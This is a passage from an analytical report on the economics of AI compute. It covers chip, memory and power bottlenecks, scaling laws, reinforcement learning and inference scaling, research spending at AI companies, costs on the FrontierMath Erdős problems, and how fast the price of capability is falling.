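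On 3 December ERCOT had still not finished its audit. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) gives 10 December as the target, with a presentation to the state's utility commission a week later. The delay may be small, because ERCOT moved forward a similar check it had planned for later in the study. In August The Texas Lawbook saw no immediate threat to the 9 April 2027 deadline for the study's results. A greater risk to developers is the moratorium on data centres that the governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has promised when she takes office.

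Export controls can prevent buyers from turning money into compute because of their nationality. American rules restrict sales of the most advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, which have to use less capable chips or find compute abroad. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, which runs on the company's own chips, has an estimated 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world, according to a report listed among Epoch AI's *Publications*. One site is weak evidence of China's total capacity, and the gap could have causes other than export controls. The restrictions also change prices elsewhere, as they did when rents for compute fell in November 2026.

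### Memory, power or chips?

Chip and memory makers say power will not be the main limit in the near future. TSMC sent teams to the United States to inspect data-centre construction and electricity supply, and reported that the cloud companies were well prepared. SK hynix expects these companies' secured power to grow by more than 100 percent in 2027 and their capital expenditure by more than 60 percent. Both firms want investors to believe that their customers can use everything they make. A partner-content article in The Information calls capital the bottleneck instead. It draws on a panel of neocloud executives, whose companies depend on raising capital, but one of them said the problem can be less about capital than about matching construction to demand.

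If power is the scarcest input, chips should pile up in warehouses, and owners should replace H100s with newer chips that do more work per watt. If chips are scarcer, finished data halls should sit empty for lack of hardware, and H100s should stay in use. The H100 renewals of early 2026 fit a chip shortage better, although existing contracts and different cooling systems would slow replacement in either case.

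If memory is what limits chip production, memory makers should gain most from the shortage and chip designers should try to use less memory. SK hynix has an operating margin of 80 percent, against 58.7 percent at TSMC, and the move to shorter memory stacks suggests that designers are economising. The margins are imperfect evidence, because TSMC may be charging less than its customers would pay. Still, memory looks like the tightest worldwide limit in late 2026, while power and permits delay projects in particular places.

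TSMC plans to more than double its 2-nanometre capacity in 2027. If SK hynix is right, much of what AI companies spend on additional chips will keep going towards higher memory prices until 2030. If power becomes the main limit first, memory prices should fall while data centres are still waiting for grid connections.

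## How much capability does more training compute buy?

Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that ten times as much training compute raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by about 15 points, or three-quarters of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The estimate probably attributes to compute some gains that came from better algorithms, and it counts only the compute used in the final training run. The research behind the estimate began by measuring something simpler, how well a model predicts text.

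### Scaling laws

Developers first pretrain a language model, which means training it to predict the next token in a large body of text. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and its loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model with an average loss of 2.0 gives the right token a geometric mean probability of 13.5 percent.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. They found that loss falls as a power of compute,

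loss ∝ compute^(−0.050),

as long as the developer divides the compute well between model size and data. Ten times the compute therefore lowers the loss by 11 percent. The trend held over more than six orders of magnitude, and details such as the model's depth and width hardly mattered. Kaplan and colleagues added that it has to flatten at some point before the loss reaches zero.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put that flattening into the formula. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens,

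loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the lowest possible loss, which is above zero because text can't be predicted perfectly. The second term shrinks as the model gets bigger, and the third shrinks as the model is trained on more text. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, because each parameter requires about two operations per token to make the prediction and four more to calculate how to adjust the parameter.

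In an example with invented round numbers, the floor is 1.70, the terms for model size and dataset size are 0.15 each, and both exponents are 0.3, so the loss is 2.00. If the developer gets ten times the compute and makes both the model and the dataset 3.16 times larger, each term falls by a factor of 3.16^0.3, or 1.41, to about 0.106. The loss falls to 1.91, and the typical probability of the right token rises from 13.5 to 14.8 percent. Another tenfold increase would lower the loss only to 1.85. If the developer had used all of the first increase for a bigger model, the loss would have been 1.925, and no model of any size could have got below 1.85 on the original data.

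Kaplan and colleagues had recommended something close to that lopsided choice. For ten times the compute, they advised a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and found that model size and token count should each grow about 3.2-fold. They attributed much of the disagreement to the learning rate, the size of each adjustment during training, which normally shrinks towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one learning-rate schedule for all their models and measured the loss partway through. That loss was higher than it would have been in runs planned to stop there, so training on fewer tokens looked less effective than it was.

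Developers had been training ever larger models on about 300 billion tokens each, including DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same compute as Gopher to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, more than 7 points above Gopher. The improvement came from a better split of compute between model size and training data, and the smaller model was also cheaper to run.

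Researchers have since refitted the constants for other data and other kinds of model. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) found that Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is also nearly optimal on a different body of text. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that parameters and data should also grow at the same pace in diffusion models, which do not write one token after another, but that the best ratio has 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data per parameter as Chinchilla's. The three methods in the Chinchilla paper itself disagree slightly, since one has data growing somewhat faster than parameters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, treats a scaling law as a local empirical model because the slope can differ from one experimental regime to another.

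The formula also shows how much text a large run needs. At 20 tokens per parameter, the run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP that costs about $0.8 billion at the one-year rental price would train a model of 2 trillion parameters on about 41 trillion tokens. A run ten times larger would need 130 trillion tokens. If developers can't find that much good text, they will get less from the extra compute than the formula predicts.

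### Why a smooth fall in loss is not a smooth gain in ability

Customers pay for finished tasks, but a 4 percent fall in loss gives little idea of which new tasks a model can finish. Loss is an average over all tokens, most of which have nothing to do with any particular skill. The same compute can also improve a given skill by different amounts, depending on the training text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) therefore fitted the Hoffmann formula to the loss on individual benchmarks and compared several ways of selecting the data.

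On long tasks, small gains in per-step reliability also produce large gains in the success rate. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and can't correct its mistakes, it completes a 100-step task 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, it succeeds 90 percent of the time.

Benchmarks have a similar threshold because an S-shaped curve links the ECI to scores. The table below uses an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2 per ECI point, and assumes that each tenfold increase in compute adds 15 ECI points.

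| Training compute | ECI | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 135 | 5% |
| 100 | 150 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 165 | 95% |

Capability rises by the same amount in every row, but someone who looked only at this benchmark would think the first tenfold increase made almost no difference and the next was a breakthrough. To predict how much a larger run will help, a developer needs tests at the right level of difficulty.

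The increase is easier to interpret in practical terms as a change in time horizon. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, so 15 points would make the horizon about eight times longer. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the method behind the ECI, gives figures that imply a smaller gain of about fourfold per tenfold increase in compute. Both gains are much larger than the fall in loss would suggest, but they are subject to all the doubts about what METR's horizon measures.

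### Where the 15 points come from

The elasticity of 6.5 is the slope from Cunningham and colleagues' regression of models' ECI scores on the natural logarithm of their training compute. A tenfold increase in compute raises the logarithm by 2.3, which adds about 15 points (6.5 × 2.3). A doubling adds 4.5 points. Each further 15 points therefore requires ten times as much compute as the last.

However, a regression across models of different ages overstates the effect of compute, because newer models tend to have better algorithms as well as more compute. Ho and colleagues tried to avoid this by comparing models within a single family, where the developer used the same recipe at several sizes. They had enough data for three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The slopes for these families are roughly 7 to 11 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute, if the conversion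 to the ECI scale uses the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

This within-family estimate is the better estimate of what a developer gains by repeating a known recipe at ten times the scale. But it rests on only twelve models, all far from today's frontier, and the newest family has a much lower slope than the other two, which Ho and colleagues could not explain. The true figure could be 15, but there is more reason to think it is lower than higher.

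Cunningham and colleagues also assume that training compute T and algorithmic efficiency A affect capability only through their product, A × T. Doubling either then has the same effect, and a slope measured for compute also applies to algorithms. They acknowledge evidence from Gundlach and colleagues that this assumption is wrong, because algorithmic progress has been faster for large models than for small ones.

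Their appendix gives an extreme example, in which capability equals T × min(A, T), where T is training compute and A is the level of algorithms. While algorithms are ahead of compute, capability equals T², so 1 percent more compute raises it by 2 percent and better algorithms add nothing. Once compute is ahead, 1 percent more of either raises capability by 1 percent. Real algorithms are unlikely to fit such a simple formula. But if new ones help mainly at large scale, a company that stops buying compute would also lose part of the benefit of its research.

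### Why the relation has weakened since 2024

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then, according to Epoch AI, the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this kind of reasoning. Differences in training compute explain little of that gap.

In its estimate of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI assumes that the company built its early reasoning models, such as o1, on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and that the additional training used 1 to 30 percent as much compute as training the base model. With a slope of 6.5, even 30 percent more compute would add less than 2 ECI points. In Ho and colleagues' data, the full o1 is ahead of GPT-4o by the equivalent of about 12 points. Some of this difference comes from the compute that o1 uses when it answers, which isn't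 counted as training compute.

Researchers also lack the data to fit a new relation. Companies have published little about the training compute of their best models since 2024. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) plots benchmark scores against compute, but leaves out o1 and many other top performers for lack of compute estimates. Among the models it includes, recent ones such as DeepSeek-R1 outperform older ones with the same compute.

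Even a published compute figure can mislead if the model was distilled, meaning trained on another model's output. The figure leaves out the compute used to train that other model, so Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate of algorithmic progress.

### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

Reasoning models get much of their ability from reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts many problems, often ones whose answers a program can check, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the kinds of attempts that succeeded. RL is part of post-training, the work developers do on a model after pretraining.

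According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models before late 2024 used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New post-training techniques then made it possible to reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In the essay's example, a company that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could cut its pretraining spending to $20 million and keep post-training at $2 million. The tenfold estimate is based on limited data, varies by benchmark and excludes the experiments needed to develop the techniques.

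Scaling up RL is a cheap way to improve a model only while RL is a small share of training compute. Epoch AI cited an estimate that RL compute could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, if RL starts at one percent of pretraining compute, it catches up after eight months. After that, another tenfold increase in RL would multiply total training compute several times.

The best public evidence on the returns to RL comes from Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on experiments. They found that performance follows an S-shaped curve with a ceiling. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, gives the formula as

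R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where R₀ is the success rate before RL, A is the ceiling, C is the RL compute, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The A and B here have nothing to do with those in the Hoffmann formula. Suppose a model starts at 30 percent, has a ceiling of 60 percent and reaches the halfway point at 10,000 GPU-hours, with B equal to 1:

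| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Success rate | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32.7% | – |
| 10,000 | 45.0% | 12.3 points |
| 100,000 | 57.3% | 12.3 points |
| 1,000,000 | 59.7% | 2.4 points |

These numbers are invented, but the fitted curves have the same shape. Khatri and colleagues tested how well they could predict such a curve by training one 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. The later results closely followed the curve they had extrapolated from the earlier ones. A developer can therefore use a short run to find out whether a long one is worth paying for.

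The ceiling applies to one model, one training recipe and one set of problems. Any curve of success rates has to flatten because the rate can't exceed 100 percent, but a developer can always move on to harder problems. Some changes to the recipe raise the ceiling, while others only get the model there sooner. Larger batches and longer answers raise the ceiling but slow the early gains. Using a bigger model helps most. The study included a larger model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, and it matched and then surpassed the smaller one with a sixth of the RL compute. Pretraining therefore still matters, because the size of the pretrained model limits what RL can add.

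These experiments are tiny by commercial standards. At $2.35 an hour, 100,000 GPU-hours cost $235,000. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. A cluster of that size would use 100,000 GPU-hours in one to two and a half hours. Nobody outside the laboratories knows whether the same curves hold for runs a thousand times larger. Cunningham and colleagues say the scaling laws for RL are largely unpublished, and ask companies to release figures for post-training compute.

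A dollar also buys less computation in RL than in pretraining, because the model spends much of its time generating attempts, which uses the chips inefficiently. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that pretraining achieves 15 to 35 percent of a chip's peak speed. For RL, it assumes 5 to 20 percent in the main text and 1 to 10 percent in the appendix. At 10 percent, an H100 at $2.35 an hour provides 1.5 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, a quarter of what it provides at 40 percent.

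### The final run is a small part of the bill

All these relations concern the run that produces the finished model, and most research compute goes elsewhere. Denain and Wu compared final runs with total spending on research and development (R&D) compute at three companies:

| Company and period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
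| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese companies, disclosed their compute spending when they went public in January 2026. The cost of their final training runs is estimated from the models' FLOP. One video model, which plausibly cost between $5 million and $51 million, makes up a large part of MiniMax's total for final runs. Without that model's family, final runs account for about 12 percent of MiniMax's compute spending.

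The OpenAI figure is uncertain because it depends on how many years the company spread its research compute costs over. Documents shown to investors in September 2024 listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion of research compute in 2024. If the period was four years, total compute spending would be $7 billion and the share of final runs about 7 percent. All three percentages are shares of spending. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the final runs' share of the FLOP is probably higher.

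The remaining money pays for trial runs, synthetic data and models that the company never releases. Much of this spending buys better algorithms, but the ECI relation leaves out their cost. GPT-5 shows how large the resulting error can be. Each earlier GPT model had used about 100 times as much compute as the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue the trend. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier. Yet GPT-5 scores about 13 ECI points higher than GPT-4.5 when the data of Ho and colleagues are converted to ECI. On the 15-point relation, a gain of that size should have taken more than seven times as much compute.

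Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI got more from RL on a smaller model than it could have got from a larger one in the time available. Post-training a model as big as GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments and more training problems, and competitors were already ahead in coding. Although the final run became cheaper, OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, since RL would soon make up so much of the total that it could not keep growing unless the total grew too.

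The price of the next 15 points therefore depends on how much new research they require. At $2.35 per H100-hour, a company that only has to repeat a known training method at ten times the scale pays about $8 billion for 5 × 10^27 FLOP. If experiments must grow in proportion, and the final run is still a tenth of total compute, the company pays $80 billion. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on all its compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

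Companies behind the frontier may spend less to gain the same points, because they can copy what has worked and avoid many of the failures. If so, a larger share of their spending should go to final training runs. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern in their data. MiniMax fits it, with the highest share, and Anthropic has accused the company of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on. Z.ai does not fit, because it is also behind the frontier but its share is close to OpenAI's.

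## How much capability does more compute at the time of use buy?

A user can get better answers from a finished model by using more inference compute on each problem. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, finds that 100 times as much inference compute commonly raises a model's score on a reasoning benchmark from about 20 to 80 percent. The user pays for the extra compute again with every question, whereas a developer pays for training compute once.

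### Ways to spend it

The simplest way to use more compute on a question is to have the model reason for longer, writing out more intermediate steps before it answers. In the middle of their range, scores rise roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of tokens. On Ord's figures, if a question costs $1 at a 20 percent success rate, it costs about $10 at 50 percent and $100 at 80 percent.

A user can also have the model attempt the problem many times and keep the best answer. Search methods evaluate partial solutions and drop the bad ones early, which saves compute but requires a way to tell whether an unfinished solution is promising.

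Several agents can also divide a problem. This helps most when the parts are separate, and the benefit doesn't always justify the extra compute. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* cites a test on open conjectures about integer sequences in which letting an agent delegate work to other agents did not change accuracy.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

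1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each independent attempt has a 5 percent chance of success, 10 attempts give a 40 percent chance of at least one success and 50 attempts give a 92 percent chance. Someone who stops at the first success needs 20 attempts on average.

All this assumes that somebody can recognise the correct answer. A user who picks one of the 50 answers at random still has a 5 percent chance of being right. Taking the most common answer works only if the model's errors are scattered. If the model gives the right answer 5 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 20 percent of the time, more attempts make it more likely that the most common answer is wrong. An imperfect check helps only up to a point. If a reviewer accepts every right answer and a tenth of the wrong ones, only about a third of the accepted answers will be right, however many attempts the model makes.

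Problems that the model can never solve limit how much extra attempts can raise its score. In the invented benchmark below, the model has a 50 percent chance per attempt on 40 percent of the problems, a 5 percent chance on another 30 percent, and no chance on the rest. The middle column assumes a perfect checker.

| Attempts per problem | Share of problems solved | Prediction from the average success rate |
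|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.5% | 21.5% |
| 10 | 52% | 91% |
| 50 | 68% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 70% | over 99.9% |

The figures in the last column are calculated as if every problem had the average success rate of 21.5 percent, and they are badly wrong after ten attempts. An average score alone therefore can't show how much repeated attempts will help.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) made repeated sampling prominent. In its main experiment, an open-weight model had up to 250 attempts at each of a set of real software bugs, with automated tests to recognise a working repair. The share of bugs fixed at least once rose from 15.9 percent with one attempt to 56 percent with 250, compared with 43 percent for the best single-attempt system. If every bug had been equally hard, 250 attempts would have fixed practically all of them, but some were much harder than others.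 On mathematical word problems, 10,000 attempts produced at least one right answer more than 95 percent of the time, but the accuracy of answers chosen by majority voting or by another model's scores stopped improving after a few hundred attempts.

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, studied how best to use a fixed amount of inference compute on competition mathematics. They compared having a model revise its own answers with a search guided by a second model that scored each step. The better method depended on the problem's difficulty. Choosing the method by difficulty matched the usual approach, generating many answers and picking the best, with about a quarter of the compute. On problems that a small model already had some chance of solving, extra inference compute could make it outperform a model 14 times larger, but on the hardest problems,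 using a larger model was more effective.

Reasoning models have since made longer reasoning the standard method, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest. Public charts make it hard to tell how much better longer reasoning is than repeated attempts. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, Ord guesses that OpenAI's o1 did better than repeated attempts would have, but finds little evidence for this in the data that OpenAI released. With a perfect checker, seven attempts raise a 20 percent chance of success to 79 percent, while longer reasoning typically needs a hundredfold increase in compute for a similar gain. But longer reasoning needs no checker, and the calculation for repeated attempts assumes that all problems are equally hard, which isn't true of the problems in a benchmark.

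### Trading training compute for inference compute

A developer can often reach the same performance with less training and more inference, or the reverse. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) examines several techniques for doing this. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* explains one of them, which is to train a smaller model on more text than the Hoffmann formula recommends. Training then takes more compute for the same quality, but each answer takes less. Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb is that each technique can reduce one kind of compute by about a factor of ten.

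*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, by the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), later compared this estimate with results on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. A model with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens to match a score that the larger model reached with 111,300. That is about 14 times as many tokens, although MIRI's text gives a figure equivalent to 25 times. The difference in compute is probably smaller, because a smaller model uses less compute per token. If model size grows with the square root of training compute, the smaller model used only about 4.5 times as much inference compute.

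Whether it is cheaper to spend more on training or on inference depends on how often people will use the model. Suppose a developer can spend $800 million on training a model that answers a question for one cent, or $80 million on one that needs ten cents to answer equally well. The model with less training is cheaper overall until users have asked 8 billion questions. A laboratory that wants a few very hard problems solved should therefore favor spending on inference, while a company with a mass-market product should train more.

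In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord reports that multiplying inference compute by 10 often improves performance as much as multiplying pretraining compute by 3 to 10. If a tenfold increase in training compute is worth 15 ECI points, a tenfold increase in inference compute would be worth about 7 to 15 points on the same problems. According to Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, training and inference compute can often be traded over a few factors of ten, but beyond that range each further saving on one takes more and more of the other.

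Cunningham and colleagues treat inference compute as an input to finding better algorithms, alongside the model's capability. If the two are strong complements, a better model adds little to research at a laboratory that lacks the chips to run it. Extra inference compute also becomes less useful if compute grows much faster than the number of human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to verify, such as making inference faster, and less with new model architectures. This is because a hundred candidate ideas are of little use to a laboratory that can't tell which one works.

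### What $300 buys on an unsolved problem

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an experiment with open problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of them, chose 68 that he considered difficult and important. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, so the experiment had an almost perfect way to recognise a correct answer.

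Five models each got one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, one for $218 and the other for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000, given $300 per attempt and a success rate of 3 percent.

Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, mostly with larger budgets. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems at a total cost of more than $220,000. It had solved two of them in the benchmark run for about $20,000, so the other three cost about $67,000 each. The extra attempts were not systematic, and a planned search might have done better.

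The benchmark run also cost more than its nominal budget. Epoch AI calculated Astra's spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices because Astra's were not yet public, and Astra's turned out to be about twice as high. Failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each, which brings the total to about $37,000. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected the score by leaving out a third solution, which had cost $405.

The successful attempts were cheap:

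| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47–271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154–249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Together they cost about $4,600, or 2 percent of the total. Nearly all the rest went to failed attempts, including 172 at 56 problems that Astra never solved. Most of the cost of a solution therefore came from finding out which problems the model could solve.

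Three failures at one problem are weak evidence that a model can't solve it, since they would happen 86 percent of the time even if each attempt had a 5 percent chance of success. But if Astra had had that chance on every attempt at all 56 problems, the probability of failing all 172 attempts would have been about 1 in 7,000. Astra probably had very little chance of solving most of these problems at the budgets it had.

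Another model may have a different ceiling. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026, twelve more than in September. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. Epoch AI doesn't give costs for outside solutions, so their costs can't be compared with Astra's $10,000.

Checking also costs money. An OpenAI model settled another of Erdős's questions with an 18-page proof in ordinary mathematical language. The later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on. Astra may have failed on some problems because it could not formalise a correct argument in time. Without Lean, Epoch AI would have needed mathematicians to read every attempt.

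### Do the gains stay expensive?

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord argues that most of the improvement in reasoning models comes from spending that recurs with every use. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumes was its base model. He measured how much better the new model did with the same number of tokens and attributed the rest of the gain to longer reasoning.

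| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Researchers at Epoch AI had earlier split the gains about equally. But they attributed all of the reasoning model's gain with reasoning switched off to training, although its answers in that mode were still about twice as long as the older model's. Ord's correction is sound, but it covers only one pair of models and the first step from ordinary to reasoning models.

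Ord also argues that more RL during training is a poor substitute for more compute at inference. On OpenAI's chart for o1, 100 times as much RL compute raised the score from about 33 to 66 percent, half as many points per tenfold increase as inference compute gave. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times as much RL compute. Because RL would soon stop being a small share of training compute, Ord concluded in October 2025 that further scaling would have to come mainly from inference.

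Epoch AI's reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026), accepts that new abilities can be expensive to use at first, and that more inference often beats more RL on tasks a model can already solve. It doubts the factor of 10,000 because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis and because better RL methods can change the slope. Its main objection is that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year. At that rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $5,000 to $10,000 in a year.

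Ord and Epoch AI differ partly because Ord discusses the cost of the best performance available, while Epoch AI discusses the cost of a fixed level of performance. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues measured both in *The Price of Progress* (2026), on benchmarks from April 2024 to November 2025. Fixed performance became about 5 to 10 times cheaper a year, while the cost of running frontier models rose 3- to 18-fold a year. A buyer who can wait a year for a given level of performance will therefore pay less for it, but one who always needs the best model will pay more each year.

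Gundlach and colleagues also estimated that, at constant cost, scores on GPQA Diamond would have risen about half as fast as they did. Higher spending mattered much less on the mock AIME, where Ord had attributed the largest share of the improvement to longer reasoning. Ord measured a single jump between two models, so his 92 percent doesn't describe all later progress. The GPQA estimate doesn't separate the effect of longer reasoning from that of larger models, which also cost more to run.

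Higher spending may also just mean that models are doing bigger jobs. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes measuring a model's cost as a share of what a human would charge. If a two-hour task costs an agent twice as much as a one-hour task, the agent is no less competitive on the longer one, because a human would also charge twice as much. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, with costs rising because tasks got larger, but its curves are made up for illustration.

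The available data give Ord some support. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord used a METR chart to estimate that GPT-5 cost $13 per hour of human work replaced on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks. That is about $10 and $240 per task, or 25 times the money for a task less than three times as long. Ord warns that the prices behind the chart may be several times too high, but such an error would inflate both figures by the same factor. The questions in Gundlach and colleagues' benchmarks stay the same, so larger tasks can't explain why frontier models cost more to run on them.

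The Erdős results support Epoch AI's doubts about Ord's broader forecast. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in all ten of its attempts, none of which cost more than $271, while the four other models failed in all eight of theirs, each with a $300 budget. Astra's tokens cost about twice as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, so it needed at most about half as many as Sol was allowed. Higher spending at the time of use therefore can't explain the improvement on those two problems.

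## How fast is a fixed level of capability getting cheaper?

The price of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls roughly 5- to 13-fold a year in studies that count every token a model uses. Other published estimates range from 7 percent a year to 900-fold a year, largely because the researchers priced different things.

The price per token is what a provider charges for a unit of text. The price of a benchmark score is what a buyer pays to run the cheapest model that reaches it. The price per completed task is what a buyer pays for work that someone can use, including failed attempts and checking. A price list shows only the price per token. To get the price of an answer, a researcher also needs to know how long the answer is:

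cost per question = price per token × tokens per question.

Suppose an older model costs $10 per million tokens and answers a question in 1,000 tokens, while a newer reasoning model costs $1 per million and uses 20,000. The token price has fallen by 90 percent, but an answer now costs two cents instead of one.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, blurred this distinction in an essay that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes. Altman wrote that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, citing a 150-fold fall in the price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. That comparison does not account for how many tokens each model needs. The fall is also equivalent to 30- to 40-fold a year, so it is poor support for a tenfold annual fall.

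### What a token costs

Providers rarely change the price of a model once it is on sale. Zhu (2026) collected 21,024 list prices for *The Price of Intelligence* and found that the price of a given model fell by only 7 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Buyers gained far more from new models, which tend to launch at about the same price as the weaker models they surpass.

To capture this gain, Zhu estimated each model's capability from its scores on up to 64 benchmarks and fitted

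log(price) = α + β × capability + month effect.

Measured by the month effects, the price of equal capability fell about 40 percent a year, or 1.7-fold, with a 95 percent interval of 10 to 59 percent. The average list price rose slightly, so all of the fall came from better models. Half of it came in two months of 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The measured price did not fall from January to July 2026.

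The 40 percent estimate depends on which benchmarks are included. Six of the ten that link older models to newer ones show signs that some models were trained on the questions. When Zhu left those six out, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the gaps between them did, and the estimated fall shrank to about 30 percent a year. Under two of Zhu's three methods, the remaining data are consistent with no fall.

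Zhu's index also doesn't account for how much each model is used. For the 56 models with usage data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, the price at equal capability fell about 7-fold a year in 2025, or 21-fold when Zhu weighted each model by the number of tokens sold. The sample is small and comes from one marketplace, but it suggests that the main index understates how much buyers gained.

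*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) instead sorts models into market tiers and finds that token prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. These rates are close to Zhu's 40 percent, but they don't hold capability fixed, because an economy model today can do much more than one from 2023.

An earlier study by Epoch AI found the fastest declines. It tracked the lowest token price among models that matched a given score on one of six benchmarks. That price fell between 9- and 900-fold a year, depending on the score. For GPT-4's level on a set of PhD-level science questions, it fell 40-fold a year. The steepest declines came in the study's last year, and Epoch AI was unsure whether they would continue.

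### What a benchmark score costs

Gundlach and colleagues calculated what each model cost to run on a benchmark by multiplying the tokens it used by the lowest price any provider charged at the time. They kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, and estimated how fast the cost of a constant score fell. It fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond (90 percent interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7 a year on the mock AIME (5.3 to 25.9). On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the estimate was 4.7 a year, but with only 13 data points the interval includes a rise in cost.

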